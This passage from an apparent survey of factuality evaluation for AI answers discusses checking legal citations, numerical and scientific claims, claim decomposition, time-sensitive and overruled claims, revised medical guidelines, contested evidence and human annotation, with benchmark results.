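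The closest work is on Chinese law. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Improving Factuality in Legal Question Answering* (2025) introduced LegalHalBench, which has 1,988 questions covering more than 800 legal provisions. It measures whether the cited statutes exist, whether they are relevant and whether the legal claims are true. *LexAgentHallu* (2026) has separate categories for invented sources and for real sources that a model misapplies. Its judge uses a checklist of expected sources, so it might count a suitable law missing from the list as an error.

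Models may cite laws more accurately than precedents. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), an annotator checked every law and precedent that models mentioned. The error rate was 14.8% for laws and 66.9% for precedents. *Place Matters* (2025), which compared legal questions about places including London and Los Angeles, found that models mostly cited statutes and other codified rules. Only 0.5% of the responses named a law that didn't exist. For answers of this kind, checking that a law exists will catch few errors, so evaluators should put more effort into checking whether it applies.

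Translating a legal answer into English adds a risk, because the nearest English term may belong to a different legal system. A grader could then check a correct claim about Vietnamese dismissal rules against American employment law and reject it. Evaluators can reduce this risk by attaching the country and original article number to each claim before translation and searching only sources from that jurisdiction.

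## Scientific and numerical claims

A scientific result, like a legal rule, holds only under certain conditions. It comes from a particular group of people or samples and usually compares two things. It also has a size, a unit, a margin of error and a certain amount of supporting evidence. An extractor that returns only "The drug reduces strokes" omits all of these details.

### A percentage-point difference misread

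Suppose a trial gives 500 adults over 65 with high blood pressure a drug for five years and another 500 a placebo. In the drug group, 30 people (6%) have a stroke, compared with 40 (8%) in the placebo group.

| Part of the claim | In this trial | What happens if a claim omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults over 65 with high blood pressure | The claim seems to cover everyone |
| Comparison | A placebo | The drug may seem better than other drugs |
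| Size of the effect | 8% had a stroke without the drug, 6% with it | A tiny benefit and a large one look alike |
| Unit | Percentage points over five years | Readers may take the difference for a relative change |
| Uncertainty | The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.2 points more strokes to 5.2 points fewer | A result that chance could explain looks certain |
| Strength of evidence | One trial of 1,000 people | One trial looks like settled knowledge |

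There are two common ways to state the size of the effect:

absolute difference = 8% − 6% = 2 percentage points
relative reduction = (8% − 6%) ÷ 8% = 25%

Suppose a model writes, "The drug reduces the risk of stroke by 2%, so someone with an 8% risk would have a risk of about 7.8%." This treats a drop of 2 percentage points as a relative drop of 2%. Among 1,000 such patients, the trial's figures imply 20 fewer strokes, while the model's answer implies about two. Whether a pipeline catches the mistake depends on which claims it extracts.

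| Extracted claim | Check against the trial | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The drug reduces the risk of stroke by 2% | The number 2 matches if the judge ignores the unit | Supported |
| The drug reduces the risk of stroke by 2% relative to the risk without it | The relative reduction is 25% | Unsupported |
| The drug lowers an 8% risk to about 7.8% | The risk falls to 6% | Unsupported |

The extractor can add "relative to the risk without it" here because the second half of the answer makes that meaning clear. If the answer contained only "by 2%", adding those words would be a guess, so the extractor should keep the original wording and the judge should mark the unit as unclear.

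### Whether judges notice a changed number

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) tested how well judges spot wrong numbers. They took true claims from *QuanTemp* (2024), a collection of real-world numerical claims, and changed the numbers to make the claims false. Each judge received the right evidence, so failed searches could not affect the results.

The table shows the percentage of claims that each judge labelled correctly. The last two columns are for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, after two kinds of training.

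| Claim | GPT-5.4 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Trained on unaltered claims | Trained on altered claims too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, unaltered | 78.1 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 93.2 |
| Wrong value, with digits and words swapped | 86.1 | 86.1 | 7.4 | 96.3 |
| Wrong value after "about" | 92.7 | 92.0 | 8.6 | 95.7 |
| Wrong range | 93.4 | 92.4 | 9.5 | 95.8 |
| Random value | 90.1 | 92.1 | 12.5 | 99.5 |
| Inverted value | 39.2 | 53.9 | 7.7 | 98.1 |
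| Value hidden behind # signs | 17.0 | 19.6 | 5.6 | 100.0 |

The model trained only on unaltered claims accepted almost every claim, true or false, so it would have ranked first in the table if the test had included only true claims. GPT-5.4 Pro caught most wrong values but rejected more than a fifth of the true claims.

GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74.0% on the altered claims, but this understates its ability because some of those claims had a number hidden, which makes them incomplete but not quite false. Without them, its average would be about 87%.

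Training on altered numbers helps, though the benefit doesn't always extend to new kinds of error. When Aarnes and Setty left inverted values out of the training data, the model caught only 67.3% of them, and when they left out hidden values, it caught 13.4%. The training carried over to Spanish, but it raised accuracy only from 96.4% to 97.5%. None of the alterations changed a unit, so the test doesn't show whether these judges would catch the mistake about strokes.

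### Tying each number to a table cell

SciLens, a system by Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), checks claims against tables and figures from research papers. It first divides a claim into central parts, which determine the verdict, and background parts, such as a proposed explanation. In the claim "Method A scored highest because it uses more data", the ranking is central and the reason is background, since a table of scores can't show why a method scored highest.

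For a table, SciLens then links each central part to a row, a column heading, a cell value and a unit. If the claim involves an average, a ratio or a difference in percentage points, the system also records the calculation. For a figure, it identifies the panel, axes and legend before it reads any values. The final rule is

supported = every central part follows from the table or figure

Words such as "all", "only" and "highest" must hold exactly, while "similar" and "slightly" allow some leeway. SciLens rejects the whole claim if a central part is unclear or missing from the table or figure. Its "refuted" label, like FActScore's "unsupported", can therefore mean only that support was not found. SciLens also ignores a false explanation unless the table or figure contradicts it.

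In *SciClaimEval*, Ho, Wu and colleagues (2026) built the test data from real sentences in 180 papers on machine learning, language processing and medicine. They created false cases by editing the table or figure, for example by changing a cell or swapping the labels in a legend. They left the sentence unchanged, so a judge can't spot a false case from the claim's wording.

Pair accuracy counts a claim as correct only if the judge accepts it with the original evidence and rejects it with the edited evidence. Guessing would give 25%. The table compares SciLens, which uses Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, with the same model answering from a single prompt.

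| Measure | Single prompt | SciLens |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy, tables | 62.7% | 67.4% |
| Pair accuracy, figures | 38.8% | 54.3% |
| Pair accuracy, all | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Macro-F1, all | 76.0% | 79.2% |

SciLens was better at catching changed cell values than swapped rows or columns. Some of the gain may come from the extra model calls and from the text versions of the tables it used as reading aids. Ho and colleagues checked 100 of these structured text versions, generated by GPT-5-nano, and found major mismatches with the original tables in 19.

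*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fourteen teams later worked with an updated version of the data. The best systems reached a pair accuracy of 98.1% by comparing the original and edited evidence side by side, but someone checking a model's answer has only one version. The best system that judged each version separately scored 73.8%, and it used Python code to check some of the conditions in a claim.

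### Searching only when the first judge is unsure

Atomic+Search, from Vinod and Erk (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Web-Conditioned Scientific Fact-Checking*, starts with a claim and one document, such as a paper's abstract. A language model splits the claim into facts of up to 25 words, and an embedding search finds the best passage for each. The first judge is MiniCheck-7B, which belongs to a family of small, cheap judges introduced in *MiniCheck* (2024). It estimates the probability that the document supports each fact:

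*pᵢ* = MiniCheck(*fᵢ* | *D*)

Here *fᵢ* is one fact and *D* is the document. The pipeline labels the fact supported if *pᵢ* is at least 0.80 and refuted if it is 0.25 or lower. Between those values, it searches trusted sites such as PubMed and the World Health Organization, then runs MiniCheck again with the new evidence. A larger model combines the results into a verdict on the whole claim. If the web evidence contradicts the document, the pipeline abstains.

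The table gives F1 scores on two sets of biomedical claims and one set about the climate.

| Test set | MiniCheck on the whole claim | GPT-5 Mini with web search | Atomic+Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioNLI-300 | 60.7% | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| PubMedFact1k | Not reported | 72.5% | 73.7% |
| CLIMATE-FEVER | 64.0% | 67.0% | 70.0% |

The pipeline improves substantially on MiniCheck alone. Its lead over GPT-5 Mini on BioNLI-300 is only 0.9 points on 300 claims, which could be chance. Most facts didn't need a search, so the pipeline may still be worth using where cost matters.

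Vinod and Erk also removed one component at a time on BioNLI-300. F1 fell to 62.0% without the search and to 60.3% without splitting. When a majority vote among the facts replaced the final model, F1 fell to 52.1%, well below MiniCheck's result on unsplit claims. Splitting can therefore worsen results if the pipeline combines the parts badly.

The lower threshold is a weak point. The 2024 MiniCheck models learned to label a claim "unsupported" whether the document contradicts it or never mentions it. If the 7B version does too, a true fact that is missing from the abstract could get a probability of 0.10, and Atomic+Search would label it refuted without running the search that could confirm it.

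### When splitting a claim helps

Tran, Mai and Le (2026), in *CREDENCE*, argue for splitting claims, using an example about APOE4, a gene variant. The claim is that APOE4 in lab-grown neurons increases production of the protein amyloid beta, increases a chemical change in another protein, tau, and causes a type of neuron to degenerate. The paper labels the first two parts true and the third false. A judge that read the whole claim accepted it, apparently because the evidence for the first two parts outweighed the problem with the third. After the claim was split, the judge rejected the third part.

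The paper labels as true a matching claim that APOE4 delays the degeneration. These labels may be the wrong way round, since APOE4 is a well-known risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. The argument for splitting holds whichever version is true, but it depends on how the pipeline combines the parts. In one place the paper describes a majority vote, which would accept the APOE4 claim by two to one, and in another it describes a rule that a single refuted part refutes the whole claim.

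Magomere and colleagues saw the same kind of error in their own system, which sometimes accepted an unsplit claim when the evidence supported only part of it.

Tran and colleagues then compared three approaches with the same judge. The table gives accuracy.

| Claims | Not split | Split by CREDENCE | Split with FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact (science) | 54.1% | 79.9% | 75.4% |
| LIAR-PLUS (politics) | 51.1% | 67.0% | 58.3% |
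| CovidFact (COVID-19) | 69.1% | 71.2% | 49.4% |
| PubHealth (health) | 68.8% | 69.9% | 68.6% |
| FEVER (Wikipedia) | 89.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |

The gain of almost 26 points on SciFact is measured against a weak baseline, the unsplit result. Of the 188 claims, 124 are false, so a judge that always answered "refuted" would score 66.0%. Splitting under the strict rule produces more "refuted" verdicts, which helps the score when most claims are false. By the paper's count, only 12% of the claims join separate assertions with a conjunction, so the problem in the APOE4 example probably explains only part of the gain.

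The 2024 MiniCheck study found no consistent benefit from splitting claims into parts. It tested a range of judges on ten datasets, including some on science and health, and accepted a claim only if every part passed. GPT-4's balanced accuracy, which gives true and false claims equal weight, rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while its cost rose from $107 to $212. The best MiniCheck model's accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.3%. Across all the judges, the changes ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2.

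The findings probably differ partly because of the evidence used to check each part. In the MiniCheck test, the judge compared every part with the same document it would have used for the whole claim. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of evidence directly, using rumours from breaking news. With correct labels for the parts, F1 rose from 0.564 to 0.627 when each part had its own hand-picked evidence. When every part had the same evidence, F1 rose only to 0.587, a gain that could be chance. With labels predicted by a model, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. Atomic+Search finds a separate passage for each fact, which may be why splitting helped there.

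The benefit of splitting also depends on the judge. The MiniCheck models were trained on examples that required checking several facts in a sentence at once, so splitting could help them less. The choice of measure affects the comparison as well, because balanced accuracy doesn't reward a judge for answering "refuted" more often.

Results for numerical claims are just as mixed. QuanTemp found that splitting claims helped, especially with comparisons between quantities, although it broke some claims into pieces that were too small. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that splitting lowered accuracy because some of the resulting questions were about side issues and misled the model. One possible remedy is to separate the central parts of a claim from the background parts, as SciLens does.

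All these studies require one verdict on the whole claim, but a factuality score needs a verdict on each part. The APOE4 sentence would score 67%, and the separate verdicts would show which part failed. For long scientific answers, the evidence therefore favours splitting claims if the pipeline finds evidence for each part separately and keeps the conditions and units attached.

### Conclusions that draw on many studies

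A single paper often can't answer a question such as whether a treatment works. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can search the research and write the conclusion themselves. The reference source was the Cochrane Database of Systematic Reviews, whose authors collect the relevant studies on a question, assess their quality and summarise their combined findings. The benchmark has 9,214 questions, and the main test used 268 from reviews too recent for the tested models to have seen in training.

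The pipeline splits both the agent's conclusion and the review's conclusion into atomic claims. It then makes each claim understandable on its own, fills in missing comparisons and conditions, and removes claims that are irrelevant to the question or repeat another claim. A judge model then labels each of the agent's claims as supported, contradicted or not supported by the review.

precision = (share of the agent's claims supported) × (1 − share contradicted)
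recall = share of the review authors' claims that the agent's conclusion supports

If an agent makes ten claims, of which the review supports six and contradicts two, precision is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. FActScore would give 0.60, because it treats a contradiction like any other unsupported claim. Recall measures how much of the experts' conclusions the answer covers, which is more meaningful than measuring coverage against a target number of claims.

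Two doctors checked the extraction on 200 sentences, which had produced 469 claims. They found 96.4% of the claims faithful to the text and 96.0% complete. The claims covered everything important in 98.0% of the sentences and avoided repetition in 90.5%. This is much stronger validation than most medical extractors have had.

Doctors also labelled 129 claims for precision and 119 for recall, with a third doctor settling disagreements. Each label took about six minutes.

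| Who agreed | Precision labels | Recall labels |
|---|---|---|
| The two doctors with each other | 69.1% | 83.2% |
| The judge model with each doctor, on average | 69.5% | 85.4% |

The judge, GPT-5.4-mini, agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with each other. But the doctors disagreed on three in ten precision labels, so the precision score for a single conclusion is uncertain even with a judge as good as a doctor.

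Agents can also find the Cochrane review online and copy its conclusion. Jung and colleagues therefore ran a version of the test that blocked the reviews and anything published after them. The table averages each score across conclusions, so F1 can't be calculated exactly from the other two columns.

| System | Cochrane reviews | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | Available | 0.628 | 0.483 | 0.508 |
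| o3-deep-research | Blocked | 0.441 | 0.342 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.1 with search | Blocked | 0.294 | 0.408 | 0.300 |
| OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors | Available | 0.580 | 0.541 | 0.522 |
| Google AI Overview | Available | 0.508 | 0.367 | 0.384 |

The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached an F1 of 0.411 with access to the reviews blocked. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 when submitted as answers, so pipeline errors explain little of the model's shortfall. The choice of reference explains more, because a correct statement fails if the review doesn't include it. Of the 129 claims that doctors labelled for precision, 56 lacked support in the review and 19 contradicted it.

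Real mistakes were still common. OpenEvidence contradicted the review at least once in 50.8% of its conclusions, even though it could have found the review. The researchers read 20 agent logs closely and found errors in combining the evidence in 18 of them. Agents overstated very uncertain findings or invented effect sizes. Only six logs had problems with finding or choosing sources.

### Why one supporting paper isn't enough

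Many pipelines accept a claim as soon as one source supports it, a rule the 2024 MiniCheck paper states explicitly. The rule works for a claim about a birthplace, which one reliable page can settle, but not for a claim about a treatment that some trials found helpful, others harmful and others ineffective.

Suppose a drug has no effect and 20 independent trials test it, each with a 5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit. The chance that at least one of them finds a benefit is

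1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

A pipeline that searches until it finds support will therefore often find some for a false claim. More searching makes this more likely.

The invented stroke trial found 30 strokes among 500 people on the drug and 40 among 500 on the placebo. Suppose a later trial with 10,000 people in each group finds 810 strokes with the drug and 800 with the placebo. Together, the trials have 840 strokes in each group, so the apparent benefit is gone. Reviewers give more weight to more precise trials and consider how well the researchers ran each one, rather than simply adding up patients as this example does. But a judge that retrieved only the first trial would still label "The drug reduces strokes" as supported.

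For general claims about what works, a pipeline should look for systematic reviews first and search for opposing results as well as supporting ones. If good studies disagree, "conflicting evidence" is a more accurate label than "supported". The narrower claim "One trial of 1,000 people found fewer strokes with the drug" can still be labeled "supported", because that trial is enough to verify it.

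## Claims whose truth changes with time

When a drug's apparent benefit disappears in a larger trial, as in the stroke example, only the evidence about the drug has changed. Other claims stop being true because the world or a rule has changed. Adding a date to the claim fixes some of these cases but not all.

| What changes | Example | Was the old claim true at the time? | Effect of adding a date |
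|---|---|---|---|
| The world | A city elects a new mayor | Yes | "Lee was mayor in 2017" stays true |
| A rule | Parliament amends a statute, or an expert body revises a guideline | Yes, under the rule then in force | "The 2017 guideline recommended the drug" stays true |
| The evidence | Better trials find that a treatment doesn't work | No, although the evidence seemed to support it | "The drug worked in 2017" is still false |

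For changed evidence, the claim has to describe the evidence itself, as in "Reviewers concluded in 2017 that the drug worked".

### Three dates behind each verdict

Judging a claim whose truth changes with time requires knowing when the model wrote the answer, when the source was last updated, and what time the claim is about. Suppose Tom Reid was director of the invented Kelbrae botanic garden until June 2024, Ann Muir was director from July 2024 to January 2026, and someone else is director now. In January 2023, the garden's web page listed Reid as director. In May 2025, it listed Muir as "director since July 2024".

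| Claim, and when the model wrote it | Source | Is it true? | Judge that ignores dates | Judge that compares dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Muir runs the garden", March 2025 | Page from May 2025 | Yes | Supported | Supported |
| "Muir runs the garden", March 2025 | Page from January 2023 | Yes | Unsupported | Can't tell |
| "Muir runs the garden", March 2026 | Page from May 2025 | No | Supported | Can't tell |
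| "Muir ran the garden in 2023", March 2025 | Page from May 2025 | No | Supported | False |

Changing only the date of the source, the date of the answer or the period the claim covers can change the correct verdict. The judge that ignores dates produces one false negative and two false positives. A verdict of "can't tell" means that the pipeline should look for a source from the right time, not that the model made a mistake.

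### Old sources that reject correct answers

A test with fixed answers can mark a correct answer wrong when its reference answer is out of date. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examined questions whose answers can change over time in five popular test sets. One set from 2023 still gives China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answers "India" loses a point.

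By July 2025, the stored answers to 24% to 64% of these questions were out of date. The researchers also calculated how often this misled the evaluation:

misleading rate = (answers that match the current fact but not the stored one) ÷ (all time-sensitive questions)

Across eight models, the rate ranged from 8% to 24%. GPT-4o mini, at 17% to 24%, lost more points than most because it often gave the current answer. Some of the apparent ageing may come from errors in the automatic search for current answers, which was right in only about 90% of the cases that people checked.

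Old text can also lead a model to give an outdated answer. Each question in BoolQ, one of the test sets, comes with a passage. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched current facts 2.7 percentage points more often than they matched the stored answers. With the passages, they matched the stored answers 12.2 points more often than current facts.

Smaller Wikipedia editions probably update later than English, but the most direct measurement covers a single fact. *Architecture for a multilingual Wikipedia* (Vrandečić, 2020) describes a check of 292 editions nine months after San Francisco elected London Breed as mayor in June 2018. Of the 86 editions that named a mayor, 62 were out of date. English Wikipedia had changed the name the minute Breed took office, but the Cebuano edition still listed Dianne Feinstein, who left the post in 1988. A scorer that used Cebuano Wikipedia as its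 reference would therefore have marked Breed wrong and Feinstein right.

Eight of the 24 up-to-date editions took the mayor's name automatically from Wikidata. Without them, only 16 of 78 editions (21%) were current. The mayor of an American city is a low priority for many editors, so facts local to an edition's readers may be current more often.

*Tracking Knowledge Propagation Across Wikipedia Languages* (Valentim, Comarela and colleagues, 2021) offers broader but less direct evidence. Across 309 editions, pages on a subject tended to appear earlier in the larger ones, but the study didn't track how soon editors corrected them. *Factual Inconsistencies in Multilingual Wikipedia Tables* (Cappa, Kong and colleagues, 2025) found examples of uneven updating in a small set of geography tables, such as two different heights for Mount Everest, but didn't measure the delay.

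### A third label for overruled decisions

In 1942, the US Supreme Court held in *Betts v. Brady* that states didn't have to provide a lawyer for every poor defendant charged with a serious crime. The Court overruled *Betts* in 1963 in *Gideon v. Wainwright*. An answer that states the 1942 rule and cites *Betts* has a real case supporting it, so a citation audit such as the one in L-MARS could pass it.

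*CaseFacts* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2026) addresses this problem with a test set that adds the label "overruled" to "supported" and "refuted".

1. A Qwen3 model wrote 10,471 claims in everyday language from expert summaries of 3,299 Supreme Court cases.
2. A second model, Gemma 3 27B, removed claims that the summaries didn't support and resolved contradictions and repetition within each case. This left 7,583 claims.
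3. The researchers looked for contradictions between cases. Checking all of the more than 25 million pairs of claims would have cost too much, so they used embeddings to select 199,203 similar pairs. Gemma found contradictions in 1,946 of them.
4. Gemma read both summaries with their dates and decided whether the later case overruled the earlier one. The researchers accepted this verdict only if the database gave the later case an outcome such as "reversed" or "remanded".
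5. A model wrote plausible false versions of supported claims to serve as refuted ones.

A weakness of the fourth step is that "reversed" normally describes what the Supreme Court did to a lower court's judgment, so it is poor evidence that the Court overruled its own earlier decision. Human checks also suggest that the "overruled" label is the least reliable. Two annotators approved 44 of 59 claims with that label (75%), compared with 92% of the others. An attorney who reviewed 50 claims from the test set found no problems.

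The finished dataset has 6,294 claims, of which 500 are overruled. The test set contains 280 supported, 177 refuted and 43 overruled claims. GPT-4o had to choose a label and list the relevant cases.

| Measure | GPT-4o from memory | GPT-4o with web search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 60.0% | 57.4% |
| Evidence score (0 to 1) | 0.232 | 0.212 |
| Combined score (0 to 1) | 0.185 | 0.169 |

The evidence score is the share of relevant cases among the model's first five, but it is zero if the model finds fewer than half of them. The combined score gives credit only when the label is also right. Web search probably did worse partly because it returned cases outside the permitted list.

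A model that answered "supported" every time would get 56% of the labels right, so GPT-4o's 60.0% is a weak result. The published scores combine all three labels, so they don't show how often GPT-4o missed an overruling. Because overruled claims make up only 8.6% of the test, a model could miss every one and still score 91.4%. A separate error rate for each label would be more useful.

Finding the right case was a large part of the difficulty. A small embedding model found 54% of the relevant cases in its first five results, and 79% after one round of training on CaseFacts.

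With only two labels, "refuted" would cover both rules the Court never laid down and rules it later abandoned. These errors need different fixes. An invented rule comes from recalling or reading the law incorrectly, but a model that repeats an overruled rule may have found the right case and missed the one that overruled it. The dataset covers only Supreme Court decisions, however, so a claim keeps the label "supported" even if Congress has since changed the law.

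### Medical conclusions that reviewers have revised

Cochrane reviewers update their systematic reviews as new trials appear. The 2011 version of one review found too little good evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. The 2019 version concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and bacterial resistance is a concern.

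*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) collects 16,501 questions from Cochrane reviews, each answered "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Reviewers had returned to 1,535 of the research questions at least once, and the answer had changed for 512 of these. Those 512 questions form the MedChangeQA test set.

Of the answers that changed, 115 (22%) switched between "supported" and "refuted". Another 237 changed from "not enough information", and the remaining 160 changed to it.

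Eight models answered the questions from memory. They gave the superseded answer in 32.0% (OLMo 2) to 40.6% (DeepSeek-V3) of cases, but guessing at random among the three answers would give it about 33% of the time. Comparing each model's answers with both the old and new labels provides stronger evidence. Six of the eight models had a higher F1 score on the old labels, but by less than 5 points. Llama 3.3 scored 7.4 points higher on the new labels. The models therefore retained some outdated conclusions, but fewer than the percentages alone suggest.

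Adding the first abstract from a PubMed search raised the F1 scores of five models by 3 to 16 points. The best model still scored only 42.2, so a single search result was not enough.

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, compiled 1,709 changes to clinical guidelines. They gave each model the old recommendation together with evidence from the new guideline, so the model did not have to search for the revised guidance.

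| What the answer did | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 90.8% | 98.0% |
| Gave clinically correct advice | 80.2% | 91.6% |
| Included the change in full | 58.5% | 77.9% |

GPT-5 graded the answers. Many of the inadequate answers had only left out a detail, and 5.9% of Qwen's answers kept outdated content. The share was higher when the guideline had changed the strength of a recommendation (10.7%) than when it had added a new one (3.0%). An extractor that drops wording such as "strongly" or "for some patients" would hide errors about a recommendation's strength.

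*Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an outdated recommendation is harder to spot when it comes with evidence that was valid under earlier standards. In claim-by-claim scoring, the statements about that evidence may all pass and raise the score of an answer whose main advice is out of date.

### Ways of handling dates

One approach is to add a date to each claim before searching for evidence. Zhuang's PASS-FC keeps any date already in the claim and converts phrases such as "three years ago" into dates. If the claim has no date, the system uses the date to which the test set's verdict applies. It accepts a claim only if the evidence covers that period.

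The United States had 93 operating nuclear reactors in 2023 and 94 in 2024, so a search without a date could support the figure of 94 for the wrong year. When Zhuang stopped adding dates to searches, average accuracy on the English test sets fell by almost 2 points, a larger drop than from removing any other component. A sensible default date for scoring a model's answer is the day the model wrote it.

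Pipelines can also exclude sources published after a certain date. *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) describes adding a "before:" filter to web searches so that evidence predates the claim. These filters are imperfect, and many pages have no clear date. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, found a trustworthy publication date for only 40% of 5,565 pieces of web evidence.

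They then removed any evidence that they couldn't date to before the claim, which left 54% of 2,513 claims with no evidence. The accuracy of the judge, Qwen3-14B, fell from 84.4% to 78.2%. It fell by only 3.1 points among claims that kept some evidence, so most of the loss came from claims that had none left.

This kind of filter is good for checking what a writer could have known, but less good for finding out what was true, because later sources often describe the past better. For instance, official figures for a year usually come out after the year ends.

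Ranking by date is less drastic than filtering. *The Next Phase of Scientific Fact-Checking* (2025) recommends prioritizing recent publications, and *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (2026) cites an earlier system whose verdicts on time-sensitive claims improved when it used dates in ranking. But a small new trial shouldn't outrank a large review from the year before. Wrong dates can also mislead the model that reads the results. In *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026), changing only the collection date attached to two versions of a text could change a model's answer.

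Judges also need training to rely on the version of a source they are given. *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence* (2021) provides pairs of claims based on edits to Wikipedia. The sentence before the edit supports one claim and refutes the other, and the edited sentence does the reverse, so a judge that answers from memory will get some of the claims wrong.

A pipeline can also search specifically for the current position, such as later rulings on the same point or the latest version of a review. Instructions alone are less effective. When Zeng and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the revised guidance, the share of answers with outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share that included the change in full barely changed, from 58.5% to 59.3%.

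### When experts disagree

Even with current sources, some claims have no settled answer, and a search often returns conflicting pages. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), 611 of 3,180 claims (about 19%) had at least one page that supported the claim and another that refuted it. Such conflicts don't prove that experts disagree, because one page may be old, unreliable or about a different group of people.

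The judge should therefore try to resolve the conflict before labeling the evidence as conflicting. The 2011 and 2019 reviews of antibiotics reach different conclusions, but the newer one replaces the older. The annotation rules in *VeriTrail* (2025) reserve the label "conflicting evidence" for conflicts without a clear resolution. *CoVer* (2026) uses a dataset that records which piece of competing evidence should take priority.

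If current guidelines or systematic reviews still disagree about the same question and the same patients, the claim needs a "contested" label, like the "unsettled" label for law. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) has a similar label, "uncertain", for scientific claims. One dissenting researcher shouldn't make a claim contested, or almost every claim would qualify.

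The wording of the answer also matters. Suppose two major guidelines disagree about whether a drug prevents migraines.

| What the answer states | Label |
|---|---|
| The drug prevents migraines | Contested |
| The drug doesn't prevent migraines | Contested |
| One guideline recommends the drug and another doesn't | Supported |
| All experts recommend the drug | False |

To avoid deciding the dispute by a scoring rule, a researcher can report a range:

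lowest precision = supported claims ÷ all claims
highest precision = (supported + contested claims) ÷ all claims

An answer with seven supported claims, one false claim and two contested ones would score between 70% and 90%, depending on how the contested claims are counted. Leaving them out would give 87.5% and hide that the answer presented two open questions as settled.

A contested label needs a date too, because experts may later agree or a settled question may reopen. In April 2020, Facebook removed posts that said people had made the COVID-19 virus in a laboratory, a claim it treated as false. As Lu and Setiawan recount, it allowed such posts again in May 2021, after the idea had begun to attract serious attention. *DeepFact* (2026) argues for test labels that people can inspect and revise. If each label comes with its sources and the date of the verdict, researchers can find the ones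 that need rechecking.

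## Native speakers and specialists as the gold standard

Researchers need human labels to find out which part of a pipeline makes the mistakes and to correct the pipeline's final score. To test an extractor, people mark the claims that add something to the answer or lose something from it. To test a retriever, they mark the passages that bear on a claim. To test a judge, they give each claim a verdict and compare it with the judge's.

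All these tests treat the human labels as the gold standard. This is reasonable for claims about a birthplace but riskier for claims about a dose, because doctors often disagree about which medical claims are false.

### What annotators decide, and from which sources

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) had doctors decide whether statements in English medical answers were true. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had native speakers of Japanese check claims against a fixed set of web pages. The table compares these tasks with those in five other studies.

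| Study | Annotators | What they decided | What they could consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | Two native speakers per language | Whether a source supports the claim | One Wikipedia page, a whole edition or the web |
| Niwa and colleagues | Three native speakers | Whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim, or doesn't settle it | Up to ten pages from approved websites |
| Kim and colleagues | Nine doctors in specialist training | Whether the statement is true | A reference answer, medical sources and their own expertise |
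| Iqbal and colleagues | Six people with a background in biomedical language processing | Whether a snippet is correct in general and for the patient | The question, the answer and doctors' labels |
| Chung and colleagues | 25 clinicians, three per statement | Whether the patient's record supports the statement | The clinical notes |
| Munnangi and colleagues | Seven doctors, medical students and researchers | Whether one clinical text follows from another | The two texts |
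| Huang and colleagues | Two of the paper's authors | Whether an extracted claim is valid | The answer it came from |

A claim's correct label can depend on which sources annotators may use, as with the moss that only a museum catalogue credits to Ruth Pellworth. Vu and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing the labels of native speakers limited to one Wikipedia page with those of people using the web. In Bengali, the labels matched for 74.1% of the claims in Gemini Pro's biographies and 62.7% of those in GPT-4's. In Spanish, the figures were 91.9% and 90.1%. Measured against the web-based labels, a judge that matched the one-page Bengali labels perfectly would still be wrong about more than a third of GPT-4's claims.

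Labels also depend on what annotators are told to do when evidence is missing. Kim and colleagues told doctors to label unverifiable claims false, so a true but obscure claim could be labelled false. Niwa and colleagues did the reverse for claims that Japan's weather agency had not announced something. Their annotators labelled such a claim supported if none of the pages mentioned an announcement.

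### What agreement figures can and can't tell you

Two annotators who label nearly every claim true will agree often even if they never read the evidence. Most studies therefore report agreement beyond chance:

agreement beyond chance = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

An annotator agreement score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two annotators, and Fleiss' kappa is used for larger groups. Krippendorff's alpha is similar but also works when some labels are missing. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently, which gives higher scores than kappa when one label is much more common than the others.

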